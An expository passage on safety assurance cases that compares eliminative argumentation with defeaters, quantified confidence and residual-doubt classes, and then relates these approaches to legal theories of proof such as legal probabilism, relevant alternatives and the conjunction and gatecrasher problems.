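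Similar questions revealed that QNX did not always send customers its regular document about safety-related bugs on time. They also raised doubts about tests in which engineers deliberately introduced errors into the core of the operating system, because these errors did not fully represent the random ones that occur in use. QNX began tracking when it sent the document and made the tests more realistic.

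This is encouraging evidence from a real product, but it comes from the company itself and has no control group. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found all the problems described in the paper, although they had not. The 2018 engineers may also have searched harder because they were trying a new method. Much of the benefit seems to have come from asking for counterexamples, which a company could do without drawing confidence maps. QNX did not use numerical scores, so its experience supports looking for defeaters but provides no evidence for counting them.

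### Grades of confidence in air traffic control

Diemert and colleagues apply a revised method to part of a safety argument for an air traffic control system, based on experience with a system that Raytheon Canada delivered to Canada's air navigation service. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software might show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that no duplicate code lasts longer than a tolerable number of seconds.

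One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code that is already in use. To remove this doubt, the engineers must show that the system detects duplicate codes and that people resolve them in time. Their evidence for detection includes software tests, simulations and historical data. But the simulations also have two defeaters. Their models may not match the real system, and they may not cover a wide enough range of conditions.

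For the second of these doubts, Diemert and colleagues write down in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify:

| Evidence that the simulations cover enough conditions | Confidence that the doubt is resolved |
|---|---|
| The simulations are based on real operations | Low |
| The simulations are based on real operations, and an analysis shows that they cover the identified hazardous situations | High |

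Confidence is low because the coverage analysis is not yet available. This also lowers confidence in the claims higher up the argument, so the engineers cannot be highly confident that they have removed the doubt about arriving aircraft. They can also see from the argument which piece of evidence to obtain next.

Goodenough and Weinstock, who helped to create the original count, also co-wrote this version, which replaces the count with four grades: unknown, low, moderate and high. Diemert and colleagues say that some doubt almost always remains in real systems, so they call a defeater "resolved" once engineers have reduced the doubt to an acceptable level. The grades distinguish a weak answer from a proof, but they also bring back the judgement that the count seemed to avoid, because engineers must decide what "high" means and how much remaining doubt to tolerate. The example shows that engineers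 can write such an argument, but it does not compare the resulting decisions with those from another method.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) cites several other reports of eliminative argumentation in real projects. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for the dissertation, 5 had used the notation for eliminative argumentation and 15 had used Goal Structuring Notation. Diemert recruited them through professional contacts, so these numbers may not be typical of the industry.

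### What a Defeater Card records

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasons for raising or dismissing them. Some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." From a review of 46 papers and their own experience, Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a standard form. Besides a version number, a date and a status such as open, mitigated or residual, the form asks six questions:

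| Question | What the card records |
|---|---|
| What? | The doubt, the part of the argument it affects and how someone found it |
| Why? | The reasons for taking it seriously, the assumptions behind it and its severity |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved and any automated tools they used |
| When? | What triggers the problem, how often it occurs and at what stage of the system's life |
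| Where? | The component and operating conditions it affects |
| How? | The response, the evidence that it works, its limitations and the remaining risk |

One example concerns a drone that must avoid other aircraft while flying beyond its operator's sight. The safety argument relies on the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The defeater described on the card is that the sensors can disagree in glare or cloud, so that the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but according to the card, this does not work on every type of drone, and the drone may still miss other aircraft. The defeater is marked "open".

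In an i|n score, this problem would count as one remaining doubt, the same as a minor gap in the paperwork. The card gives a reviewer enough information to treat them differently. Engineers must also record their reasons for dismissing a doubt, which makes them more accountable for the decision. This adds paperwork, and Gohar and colleagues accept that projects will have to balance completeness against the time available.

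The cards do not prevent what Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking", in which developers choose or classify defeaters to make a safety case look stronger than it is. A developer could complete fifty careful cards about minor problems and omit a serious one. Gohar and colleagues suggest that formal criteria for completeness, automated searches of failure records and assessment by outsiders could help.

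### Whether the method improves decisions

No controlled study has shown that eliminative argumentation leads to better decisions about whether a system is safe enough to use. Goodenough and colleagues said in 2012 that they had yet to show it was useful in practice. In 2016 Graydon knew of no study showing that counting eliminated defeaters had benefits, or that any benefits outweighed the harm from misleading scores. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate their cards on two systems and leave user studies for later.

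In a controlled study, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same safety cases, some containing known flaws, and ask only one group to use defeaters. They could then compare how many flaws each group found and how often it accepted an unsafe system or rejected a safe one. A third group could look for counterexamples without using the notation, to test whether QNX's results came from the method or just from asking reviewers to look for counterexamples.

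## Using defeaters and probabilities together

An assessor who wants to know both what is still in doubt and how much it matters has to apply defeaters and probabilities to the same safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a framework that includes both, and in later work they described this order of assessment:

1. Search for defeaters and resolve each one. Developers may show that a defeater does not hold, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or openly accept it as a residual doubt.
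2. Judge whether the argument is logically sound. Each claim must follow from the claims below it, and assessors must accept the evidence and assumptions at the bottom.
3. Assign probabilities to the evidence and assumptions, and combine them into confidence in the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes list logic before defeaters, and they let developers work on both at once. They always put probability last because they think a calculation can measure the strength of a sound argument but can't establish that an argument is sound.

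An assessor can accept every step of a sound argument and still be only 95% confident in its top claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that soundness is itself a human judgement. For example, an argument may depend on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect. The 95% figure doesn't determine whether the assessor accepts the case, but it can help developers judge how much evidence a less critical system needs.

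### Indefeasibility

The verdict that an argument is sound must also be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change it. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this condition from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. These follow the same pattern as an earlier example from Bertrand Russell, in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is justified and true, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

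One solution is to require that a justification have no undefeated defeaters. Alice's has one, because she would stop relying on the clock if she learned that it had stopped. Requiring no defeaters at all would be too strict, as another standard example shows. Someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, which would defeat the witness's belief. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom took the book. Her dementia defeats the defeater, so the witness's justification meets the requirement.

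Rushby's definition of indefeasibility differs from the philosophers' because they want to define knowledge, which requires truth, while engineers can only aim for a well-justified belief. Rushby calls a case indefeasible when no new information would make people retract their belief in it or, "more realistically", when they cannot imagine any such information.

Nobody can confirm that a case meets the stricter standard, because nobody knows what future information will show. Bloomfield and Rushby set a similarly strict standard when they wrote that a case loses indefeasibility if there may be doubts nobody knows about, since there may be such doubts about almost any system. People can meet the weaker standard, but they can do so just by failing to imagine what could be wrong. For example, Alice would meet it if it had never occurred to her that clocks can stop.

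Rushby tries to close this gap by requiring developers to argue that they have considered everything relevant. Sometimes they can list everything. For example, if a system's three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and the connections between them add at most 1, the system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds. But there is no definitive list of hazards, so to claim that they have found every hazard, developers need evidence about their search, including how well the same method has worked before.

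This moves the doubt to a place where reviewers can challenge it, which is better than leaving it unstated but does not remove it. A review can therefore meet the standard of indefeasibility if people search seriously for objections and leave no credible one unanswered, but this cannot guarantee that the verdict will survive later discoveries. Rushby expects this to be particularly difficult for self-driving cars and other systems whose learned software is opaque and whose surroundings are not fully known, because engineers cannot list all the possibilities in advance. He suggests gathering some of the evidence for such systems while they operate.

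Rushby also distinguishes "graduated" doubts, which come in degrees, from "noetic" ones, which make evidence worthless. Testing covers only some inputs, which leaves a graduated doubt that engineers can reduce by running more tests. If they tested the wrong version of the software, the doubt is noetic, and more tests of that version will not help. Engineers must eliminate noetic defeaters, but they can choose how much graduated doubt to tolerate. The aviation standard DO-178C, for instance, has fewer objectives for less critical aircraft software, with 71 for the most critical level and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three. This distinction is a good reason to use both measures, since a probability can express graduated doubt, while a list of defeaters can show whether any noetic ones are still open.

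### How one defeater defeats another

Bloomfield and colleagues mark every claim as true, false or unsupported. Raising a defeater makes the claim it targets unsupported, even before anyone investigates. If the defeater is true, the claim stays unsupported and the engineers must change the argument or the system. If the defeater is false, the claim returns to its earlier status. Engineers can refute a defeater with contrary evidence or with a second defeater aimed at it.

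Their example is a newly installed electric light. The engineers argue that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, and that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer objects that these checks are not enough, because any of the three parts might work now but fail soon. The engineers reply that the bulb is a long-life LED, but they have no answer yet for the switch or the wiring. The objection therefore remains open, and the claim that the light works is unsupported. The engineers should revise the claim to say how long the light must keep working.

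A second defeater needs to add a new point. If the reviewer says that the bulb will fail soon, the engineers can't answer the objection merely by denying it. They need a reason to reject it, such as the LED's long life.

A false sub-claim also leaves the claim above it unsupported, not false. If engineers argue that a program is correct because an inspection found no faults, but nobody did the inspection, the argument fails but the program may still be correct. Concluding that the program is incorrect would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

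### Positive and eliminative arguments compared

Engineers can also build the whole argument from defeaters. They start with the exact opposite of the claim they want to establish, then refute every reason to believe that opposite.

| | Positive argument | Eliminative argument |
|---|---|---|
| Starting claim | The light works | The light is faulty |
| Sub-claims | The bulb works, the switch works **and** the wiring works | The bulb is faulty, the switch is faulty **or** the wiring is faulty |
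| What the engineers must do | Establish all three | Refute all three |
| What else must be true | Nothing else could stop the light from working | Nothing else could stop the light from working |

The eliminative form has no logical advantage. In standard logic, refuting "the light is faulty" establishes that the light works, so both arguments reach the same conclusion. They also depend on the same assumption about completeness. Refuting three possible faults shows that the light works only if no other faults are possible, and ignoring this condition would again be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

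Any advantage of eliminative argumentation is psychological. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that it guards against confirmation bias and cite successful uses on real systems, but they prefer a positive argument with defeaters recorded beside it. They also report a disagreement about whether evaluators of a finished case should see its defeaters. One colleague, Shankar, says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But some evaluators may want to know which objections the developers considered and how they answered them.

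### Classes of residual doubt

Developers cannot remove every defeater, and some are not worth removing. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining doubts by the risk they pose.

| Class | Meaning | Treatment or example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses an unacceptable risk | Developers must eliminate or reduce it |
| Minor | One doubt is acceptable, but many together might not be | Automated code checks that people must review by hand: 10 may be acceptable, but not 100 |
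| Manageable | A group of minor doubts poses an acceptable risk in total | The group may remain |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts pose an acceptable risk in total | Warnings about programming style |

Assessors classify a doubt by combining the likelihood that they are wrong to leave it unresolved with the worst harm that could follow. Suppose each unresolved code check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a dangerous fault, and the operator will accept a total chance of up to 1 in 500. Ten such checks add up to at most 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but a hundred could add up to 1 in 100, five times the limit.

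The classes address a weakness of counting defeaters, which is that a trivial doubt counts as much as a serious one. But to use them, assessors must judge likelihood and severity before they have declared the argument sound. Logic and probability are therefore less separate than the order of assessment suggests, although assessors may make these early judgements without numbers.

Assessors also think about probability when deciding whether to accept evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle that performed well on the previous version of a system, before some requirements changed. For the changed requirements, the good record is about equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound, so it provides no support. Assessors can find this defeater by comparing the two likelihoods, without calculating either.

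### The risk if the argument is wrong

In the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby propose for total risk, P(ok) is confidence in the safety argument, and R(ok) and R(not ok) are the risks if it is right or wrong:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

They adapt it from "chain of confidence" reasoning in guidance on nuclear software that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2018.

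In an example with invented numbers, the engineers of the chemical plant's shutdown system are 95% confident in their argument. If it is correct, the system fails on 0.0005 of demands. Their one remaining doubt is whether the valves close during a power cut. One demand in twenty comes during a power cut, so if the valves do not close then, the system fails on about 0.05 of demands. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0030 failures per demand. About 84% of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

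| Improvement (illustrative) | P(ok) | R(ok) | R(not ok) | Total risk per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0030 |
| Halve the failure rate with normal power | 0.95 | 0.00025 | 0.05 | 0.0027 |
| Obtain evidence that the valves close in a power cut | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Add a backup that prevents 90% of failures in a power cut | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0007 |

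Making the system more reliable under normal power barely reduces the total. The backup reduces it most, even though it doesn't make the engineers more confident in their original argument.

The engineers can estimate R(not ok) here only because they know what might be wrong. They could not do so for an unidentified defeater. If they cautiously assume that the system always fails when the argument is wrong, the total rises to about 0.05, seventeen times the first estimate. The formula then equals the worst-case bound x + y − xy, where x is the doubt and y is the claimed probability of failure.

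### Giving uncertainty its own value

Subjective logic combines the two measures differently, in that a defeater can shift belief, disbelief and uncertainty by degrees. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies it to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

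The uncertainty is tiny because there were so many observations, and it would be just as small if the test scenes did not resemble real roadworks. The method's designers therefore add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the data. As with Keynes's weight of evidence, someone has to judge the relevance of the data as well as the amount.

A runtime monitor checks whether the software is missing too large a share of the cones. Confidence rises gradually while there are no violations, but a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief, leaving uncertainty unchanged. The designers chose this rule so that confidence responds quickly to danger, and they accept that its results differ from those of Bayes' theorem. The rule makes sense for a warning system, but an assessor should not use the result as P(ok) in the risk formula without further justification.

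Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid numbers altogether. They call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise uncertain. Knowledge is strong if it meets four conditions:

- The evidence consistently points one way, and people have actively looked for evidence against it.
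- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

If knowledge about a claim is weaker, assessors may still treat the claim as an assumption, provided someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true.

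One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. The tool matches experts who look at the same photographs, and the knowledge behind this result is strong. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. This defeater is unresolved, so the top claim is uncertain however good the test results are.

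Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a probability by giving the claim a 50% chance whenever the justification for an inference fails, but they advise against doing so. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident in the test result and 60% confident that photographs are a fair substitute for inspection. The claim's probability would be 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 79%. That number looks more precise than the assessor's knowledge justifies, and a reader can't tell from it that the use of photographs is still in question.

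Hafver and colleagues' method keeps the question visible, but it treats every uncertainty as a reason not to accept the argument. A trivial gap therefore prevents acceptance just as a serious one does, unless developers can resolve the gap or control it as an assumption. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### Whether a defeater is a share of probability

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their newer method with diagrams in which a rectangle represents all the doubt about a claim. The rectangle contains "concerns", each a specific scenario in which the claim is false. Testing eliminates some concerns and static analysis eliminates others, and confidence is the share of the rectangle that the eliminated concerns cover. This suggests that each defeater has a probability, which is added to confidence when engineers eliminate that defeater.

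That works fairly well for a rebutting defeater such as "The valves stick open", which describes a way for the shutdown claim to be false, so an assessor can ask how likely it is. It works less well for defeaters that attack evidence or inferences. Suppose an assessor was 80% confident that the shutdown software had no fault that could block the signal, and a clean inspection raised this to 95%. The assessor then learns that there is a 10% chance that the inspectors examined the wrong version. If they did, confidence should return to 80%, so overall confidence is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%. The defeater has a 10% probability but lowers confidence by only 1.5 percentage points.

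The diagrams also leave out what the assessor believed at the start. If testing eliminates 95% of the doubt, confidence is 95% only for someone who began with no confidence. For someone who was already 80% confident, doubt falls from 20% to about 1%, so confidence is about 99%.

A supporter of eliminative argumentation could accept these corrections and still object that a share of probability does not show what the doubt is. Eliminating many unlikely concerns may also raise overall confidence enough to hide a serious one, whereas an open defeater stays open no matter how many others the engineers eliminate.

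The order of assessment answers much of this objection, because engineers must resolve or explicitly accept every known defeater before anyone calculates confidence, and they can keep the list afterwards. The remaining probability of error is then mostly the chance that they wrongly dismissed a defeater or missed one. An assessor could write an estimate beside each entry, such as a 1% chance that the engineers were wrong to rule out sensor drift and a 2% chance that they were wrong about late valve closure. The list would also need an entry for defeaters nobody has thought of, and the assessor would have the least evidence for that estimate.

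## Which theory of legal proof each approach resembles

Courts also have to decide how much evidence is enough when certainty is impossible, and legal scholars disagree about whether that standard can be expressed as a number. Goodenough and colleagues compare a safety case to a legal case, because both combine evidence with an argument about why it supports a claim. In this comparison, the developer is like a prosecutor or plaintiff, who has to prove the claim, and the assessor is like the judge or jury. Accepting an unsafe system corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

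American courts use three main standards of proof. Most civil claims require a "preponderance of the evidence", some more serious matters such as child custody require "clear and convincing evidence", and criminal convictions require proof "beyond reasonable doubt". Legal scholars and philosophers have proposed several theories of what it takes to meet these standards, and four are closely relevant to safety cases.

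### Four theories of proof

Legal probabilism treats a standard of proof as the probability that a claim must reach, given the evidence. Georgi Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* gives the usual figures as 50% for a preponderance, 70% or 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and 90% or 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most probabilists treat probability as a degree of belief based on the evidence, as Bloomfield and Littlewood do in engineering. Probabilists remain a minority among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021).

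A probabilist can derive the threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake does. A conviction is justified when:

P(guilty) / P(innocent) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one

If convicting an innocent person is nine times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 90% probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%. By the same reasoning, an operator who thinks that using an unsafe system is 99 times worse than rejecting a safe one should require more than 99% confidence. If the probabilities are accurate, the operator can then expect at most 1% of the accepted systems to be unsafe, and fewer if confidence in those systems is well above the threshold.

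Cohen rejected this theory partly because ordinary probability makes the merits of the two sides add up to a fixed total. If the plaintiff's case has a probability of 60%, the defendant's must have 40%. The plaintiff's case then couldn't be better in one lawsuit than in another if the defendant's was equally good in both, yet lawyers sometimes say this happens. In Cohen's theory, each side's case has its own grade of inductive support, and a trial is a contest between the two. A civil claim needs enough support for reasonable people to believe it, and a criminal charge has a separate threshold.

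Probabilists reply that a claim can be improbable even when the only evidence supports it. Suppose that evidence is a rumour that the defendant spent the evening at a bar. The probability that the defendant was there may be low, but the rumour isn't strong evidence that the defendant was somewhere else. Its likelihood ratio is slightly above one, so it weakly supports the claim that the defendant was at the bar and is slight evidence against the alternative.

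Relative plausibility is the theory that judges and juries compare competing explanations of the evidence instead of computing a probability. The legal scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argued in 2008 that the version of events that best explains the evidence should win. In the form they defended in 2019, a plaintiff wins a civil case if the best explanation makes the defendant liable. A court can convict a criminal defendant only if some plausible explanation includes guilt and no plausible explanation fits innocence.

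Allen and Alex Stein claim that fact-finders actually decide most cases this way. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025) criticizes the theory but accepts that it has a fair amount of support among American legal academics. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had earlier proposed a similar theory, that jurors turn the evidence into stories and choose the one that is most coherent and complete and best fits the evidence.

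Gardiner's own theory comes from work on what it takes to know something. A father at the zoo sees a striped animal and tells his daughter that it is a zebra. If he can't tell a zebra from an okapi, he doesn't know that it is a zebra, because zoos often keep okapis. He could rule out an okapi by reading the sign on the pen. He also couldn't tell a zebra from a cleverly disguised mule, but that possibility is so far-fetched that he can ignore it. In the same way, a party in court proves a claim by ruling out the relevant alternatives, which are the ways the claim could be false that can't properly be ignored. Under a stricter standard of proof, the party must also rule out more far-fetched alternatives.

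In Gardiner's main example, a woman says that a man agreed to a contract, and he denies it. Each row of the table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Standard | Doubts she must deal with | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | She misunderstood him, or misremembers how the negotiation ended | A written contract with his signature |
| Clear and convincing | She forged the signature, or tricked him into signing | His secretary testifies that he said that morning that he would sign |
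| Beyond reasonable doubt | He changed his mind and she forged it, or she and the secretary are conspiring | A notary's stamp, and the notary's sworn statement that records of the signing exist |

The notary could also be part of the conspiracy, but a court may normally dismiss that as fanciful. Evidence usually splits a doubt into more specific possibilities, some of which conflict with the evidence while the rest are too remote to matter. How remote a possibility is depends largely on what tends to happen in the world. If police officers often plant drugs, a jury that ignores this possibility makes a mistake, even if no juror thought of it.

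Sarah Moss, another philosopher, combines relevant alternatives with probability. For Moss, a civil verdict requires at least 50% confidence that the defendant is liable, and that confidence must amount to knowledge. Moss adds that people should keep in mind that any individual may be an exception to a statistical rule. Gardiner objects that a juror who ignores this advice could count as knowing more than one who follows it, because the neglected possibility might never become relevant. A defeater list has the same weakness if a doubt counts only once someone has written it down.

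### The conjunction problem

Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. Given the evidence, each element has a probability of 70%, above the civil threshold of 50%. If the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the plaintiff loses. This is the conjunction problem, which Cohen raised in 1977. It troubles probabilists because common-law courts arguably treat a claim as proved once each of its elements is proved. With ten independent elements, each would need a probability of about 93% for the whole claim to reach 50%.

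The product rule for safety arguments uses the same multiplication. Lawyers can ask whether a claim should become harder to win merely because the law divides it into more elements. Engineers have less reason to resist the result, because a shutdown system becomes less likely to work as the number of parts that could fail increases.

Assurance 2.0 still has a version of the legal problem. Bloomfield and Rushby follow the courts' rule by asking assessors to accept each sub-claim and then, if the inference is sound, the claim above it. The later confidence calculation uses the product rule or something similar, so an assessor can accept every claim in a long argument and then find that confidence in the top claim is low. These results are compatible only if accepting a claim is different from being confident in it, which is close to Cohen's view.

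The statistician Philip Dawid replied to Cohen in 1987 that the problem disappears if courts measure support by the likelihood ratio. Suppose the evidence raised the probability of each element from 50% to 70%. The odds of each element then rose from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The probability of both elements together rose from 25% to 49%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. The evidence therefore supports the combined claim more strongly than it supports either element.

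That doesn't always happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Rafal Urbaniak that the combined ratio can be lower than the separate ones. If the evidence for one element had a ratio of 10 and the other stayed at 2.3, the combined ratio would be 5.25, about half the larger one. In any case, the reply would not help someone deciding whether to use a system. The likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence has changed the assessor's confidence, but the risk depends on the resulting confidence, which is still 49%.

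Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, suggested in 2012 that courts should compare the plaintiff's account with each specific alternative. In the driving case, the probability is 49% that both elements are true, 21% that only the first is true, 21% that only the second is true, and 9% that neither is true. The plaintiff's account is more probable than each alternative, so the plaintiff wins. Urbaniak objects that Cheng has divided the defence into three parts. The driver needs only at least one element to be false, and the probability of that is 51%.

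Applying Cheng's method to the chemical plant's shutdown system shows why Urbaniak's objection matters in engineering. The assessor was 90% confident in the sensors, 85% in the software and 80% in the valves.

| Possibility, if the three are independent | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three sub-claims are true | 61.2% |
| Only the valve claim is false | 15.3% |
| Only the software claim is false | 10.8% |
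| Only the sensor claim is false | 6.8% |
| Two or three are false | 5.9% |

The account in which everything works is four times as likely as the next most likely account, but the probability that something is wrong is almost 39%. A fault in any part endangers the people near the plant, so an assessor has to add up the probabilities of the alternative accounts.

A third reply is to assess the whole claim given all the evidence, without first assigning a separate probability to each element. Allen and Pardo, who oppose legal probabilism, recommend this, and so do some probabilists, who would use Bayesian networks. This deals with elements that depend on each other, but it won't make independent elements jointly more probable than 49%.

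The theories that don't use ordinary probability handle conjunction more easily. Cohen's rule gives two claims together the lower of their grades. In Gardiner's theory, evidence that rules out every relevant way for each of two elements to be false also rules out every relevant way for the pair to be false. Eliminative argumentation works similarly, since a parent claim inherits the defeaters of its sub-claims and has none open if they have none open. But all three share a weakness, which is that many remote possibilities can add up to a serious risk. Bloomfield and Rushby try to deal with this through their class of "minor" doubts.

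### The gatecrasher case

In Cohen's other famous problem, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. If a preponderance of the evidence means a probability above 0.5, the organisers can sue A for the price of admission and win.

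Cohen thought this clearly unjust. The organisers could bring the same case against everyone in the seats and collect 1,000 admission fees, although everyone agrees that 499 people had paid. The threshold rule would lead to 499 wrong verdicts, compared with 501 if the organisers lost every case. The rule is therefore slightly more accurate, but few people think that justifies ruling against A.

| Theory | Who wins? | Reason |
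|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | The organisers | 50.1% is more than 50% |
| Cohen's inductive support | A | The evidence includes nothing that tests whether A paid |
| Relative plausibility | A | Paying explains A's presence as well as climbing the fence does, so the organisers have no better explanation |
| Relevant alternatives | A | Paying is an ordinary thing for a spectator to do, and the evidence does not address it |

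Probabilists have tried to reach the same verdict. One proposal lowers the probability because the evidence is suspiciously thin, but in this case nobody is hiding anything. Another uses the likelihood ratio again. The organisers could produce their figures whether or not A had paid, so the ratio appears to be one, which would mean the figures are no evidence about whether A paid. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Dahlman calculates a ratio well above one under plausible assumptions, while Marcello Di Bello argues that it is unknown.

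A few probabilists accept the threshold rule's verdict. They point out that eyewitnesses are often wrong and that relying more on statistics should make trials more accurate. Some American appellate courts have also allowed convictions that depend almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search. In a Missouri case, the chance that someone else was the source was one in a quintillion. Whether such a match counts as bare statistical evidence is disputed. One difference from the rodeo figures is that the laboratory would probably have found no match if the defendant's DNA had not been at the scene.

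This difference matters when a safety claim rests only on test statistics. If a system has a pfd of 0.001 or worse, its chance of passing 4,603 random tests is below 1%. The test record therefore depends on whether this particular system is reliable, as a DNA match depends on who left the sample. A claim about the pfd is also a claim about a rate, like the claim that 501 of the 1,000 people at the rodeo did not pay. The rodeo figures establish that rate, even though they are poor evidence that A in particular did not pay.

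A developer's past record is much more like the rodeo figures. If 95% of a developer's earlier products had no faults, that figure would be the same whether or not the new product has a fault. An assessor who approved the new product on this basis alone would treat it as the organisers treated A.

A past record also raises the "reference class problem": the same case belongs to many groups with different statistics. In 1991, customs officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.4 grams of heroin. To estimate how much he had smuggled on seven earlier trips, the prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers from the same airport and calculated a 99% probability that the total was at least 2,090.2 grams. A defense expert objected that smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, in which case the data would be weak evidence about early trips. An assessor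 has to make similar choices about a developer's record, such as whether to count all its products or only those as complex as the new one.

Bare statistics about a group are less objectionable in engineering, because part of the objection in court is that the person being judged has a right to an individual judgement, which a shutdown system does not have. A regulator who approved a thousand products at 95% prior confidence might reasonably care most about how many would fail. But Dahlman also argues that verdicts based on bare statistics give people no extra reason to obey the law, because they treat lawful and unlawful behaviour alike. This argument applies to engineering too, because a developer who can win approval on past successes alone has less reason to take care with the next product.

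Gardiner's objection applies to test statistics when the tests leave out an ordinary way for the system to fail, such as a power cut. Gardiner uses a real lawsuit to show that other evidence can have the same problem. One night in 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car. She sued the only company with a franchise to run buses on that street. The court ruled against her because private or chartered buses could also use the street. Smith's evidence included no statistics, but it did nothing to rule out this ordinary alternative. Similarly, a formal proof that the shutdown software is correct would do nothing to rule out a failure of the valves.

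### What quantified confidence shares with legal probabilism

Like legal probabilism, Bloomfield and Littlewood's approach expresses the strength of a case as a degree of belief, revises it with Bayes' theorem and can compare it with a threshold based on how harmful a wrong decision would be. The two also share weaknesses, some of which have appeared in court cases with well-documented mistakes.

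One mistake is the "prosecutor's fallacy". Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unrelated people would also match. If the probability that the defendant was the source was 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%. The fallacy is to conclude that it is 95%. Engineers make the same mistake if they reason that a system that passes its tests is 99% likely to be good because a bad system would pass only 1% of the time. For 4,603 tests, that conclusion happens to be about right if the assessor began by treating every pfd as equally likely, but not if the assessor had good reason to expect a worse system.

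Another mistake is to multiply probabilities without checking that they are independent. Sally Clark, a British woman, lost two baby sons in 1996 and 1998. At her trial for murder, a paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. But a genetic or environmental cause that affected the first child could also have affected the second. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Engineers risk the same error when they multiply the doubts left by two argument legs.

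Both approaches also need a starting probability. A court that began at 50% would hardly be presuming the defendant innocent, and any lower figure looks arbitrary. Some probabilists therefore calculate results for a range of starting values. Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the worst case. In engineering, the conservative assumption is always that the system is less reliable. Caution is harder to define in a civil trial, because an assumption that is cautious for one side is unfair to the other.

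Assurance 2.0 matches a pure threshold theory less closely than the earlier work on confidence does. Under a pure threshold theory, any safety case would be acceptable if its probability was high enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also require a sound argument with no unexamined defeaters, so their method is closer to probabilist theories that add a second condition to the threshold, such as Moss's, which requires knowledge.

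### Where eliminative argumentation fits

Eliminative argumentation comes from Cohen, both directly and through Schum, whose examples came largely from the law of evidence. Goodenough and colleagues cite Cohen's books for the method and the i|n notation, and Schum for Bacon's original idea. They present their measure as an alternative to the ordinary probabilities that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright used.

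The method has, however, moved away from Cohen's ordered series of tests. It now involves answering every credible doubt and ignoring the rest, much as a plaintiff does in Gardiner's theory. Gardiner was writing about courts, and the engineers had developed their method several years earlier.

The two also divide doubts in similar ways. The keypad engineers began with the doubt that users might misread the markings and ended with narrower ones, such as that the experts might have reviewed an out-of-date design. In Gardiner's example, the doubt that there might have been no contract eventually becomes the doubt that the woman, the secretary and the notary might all be lying.

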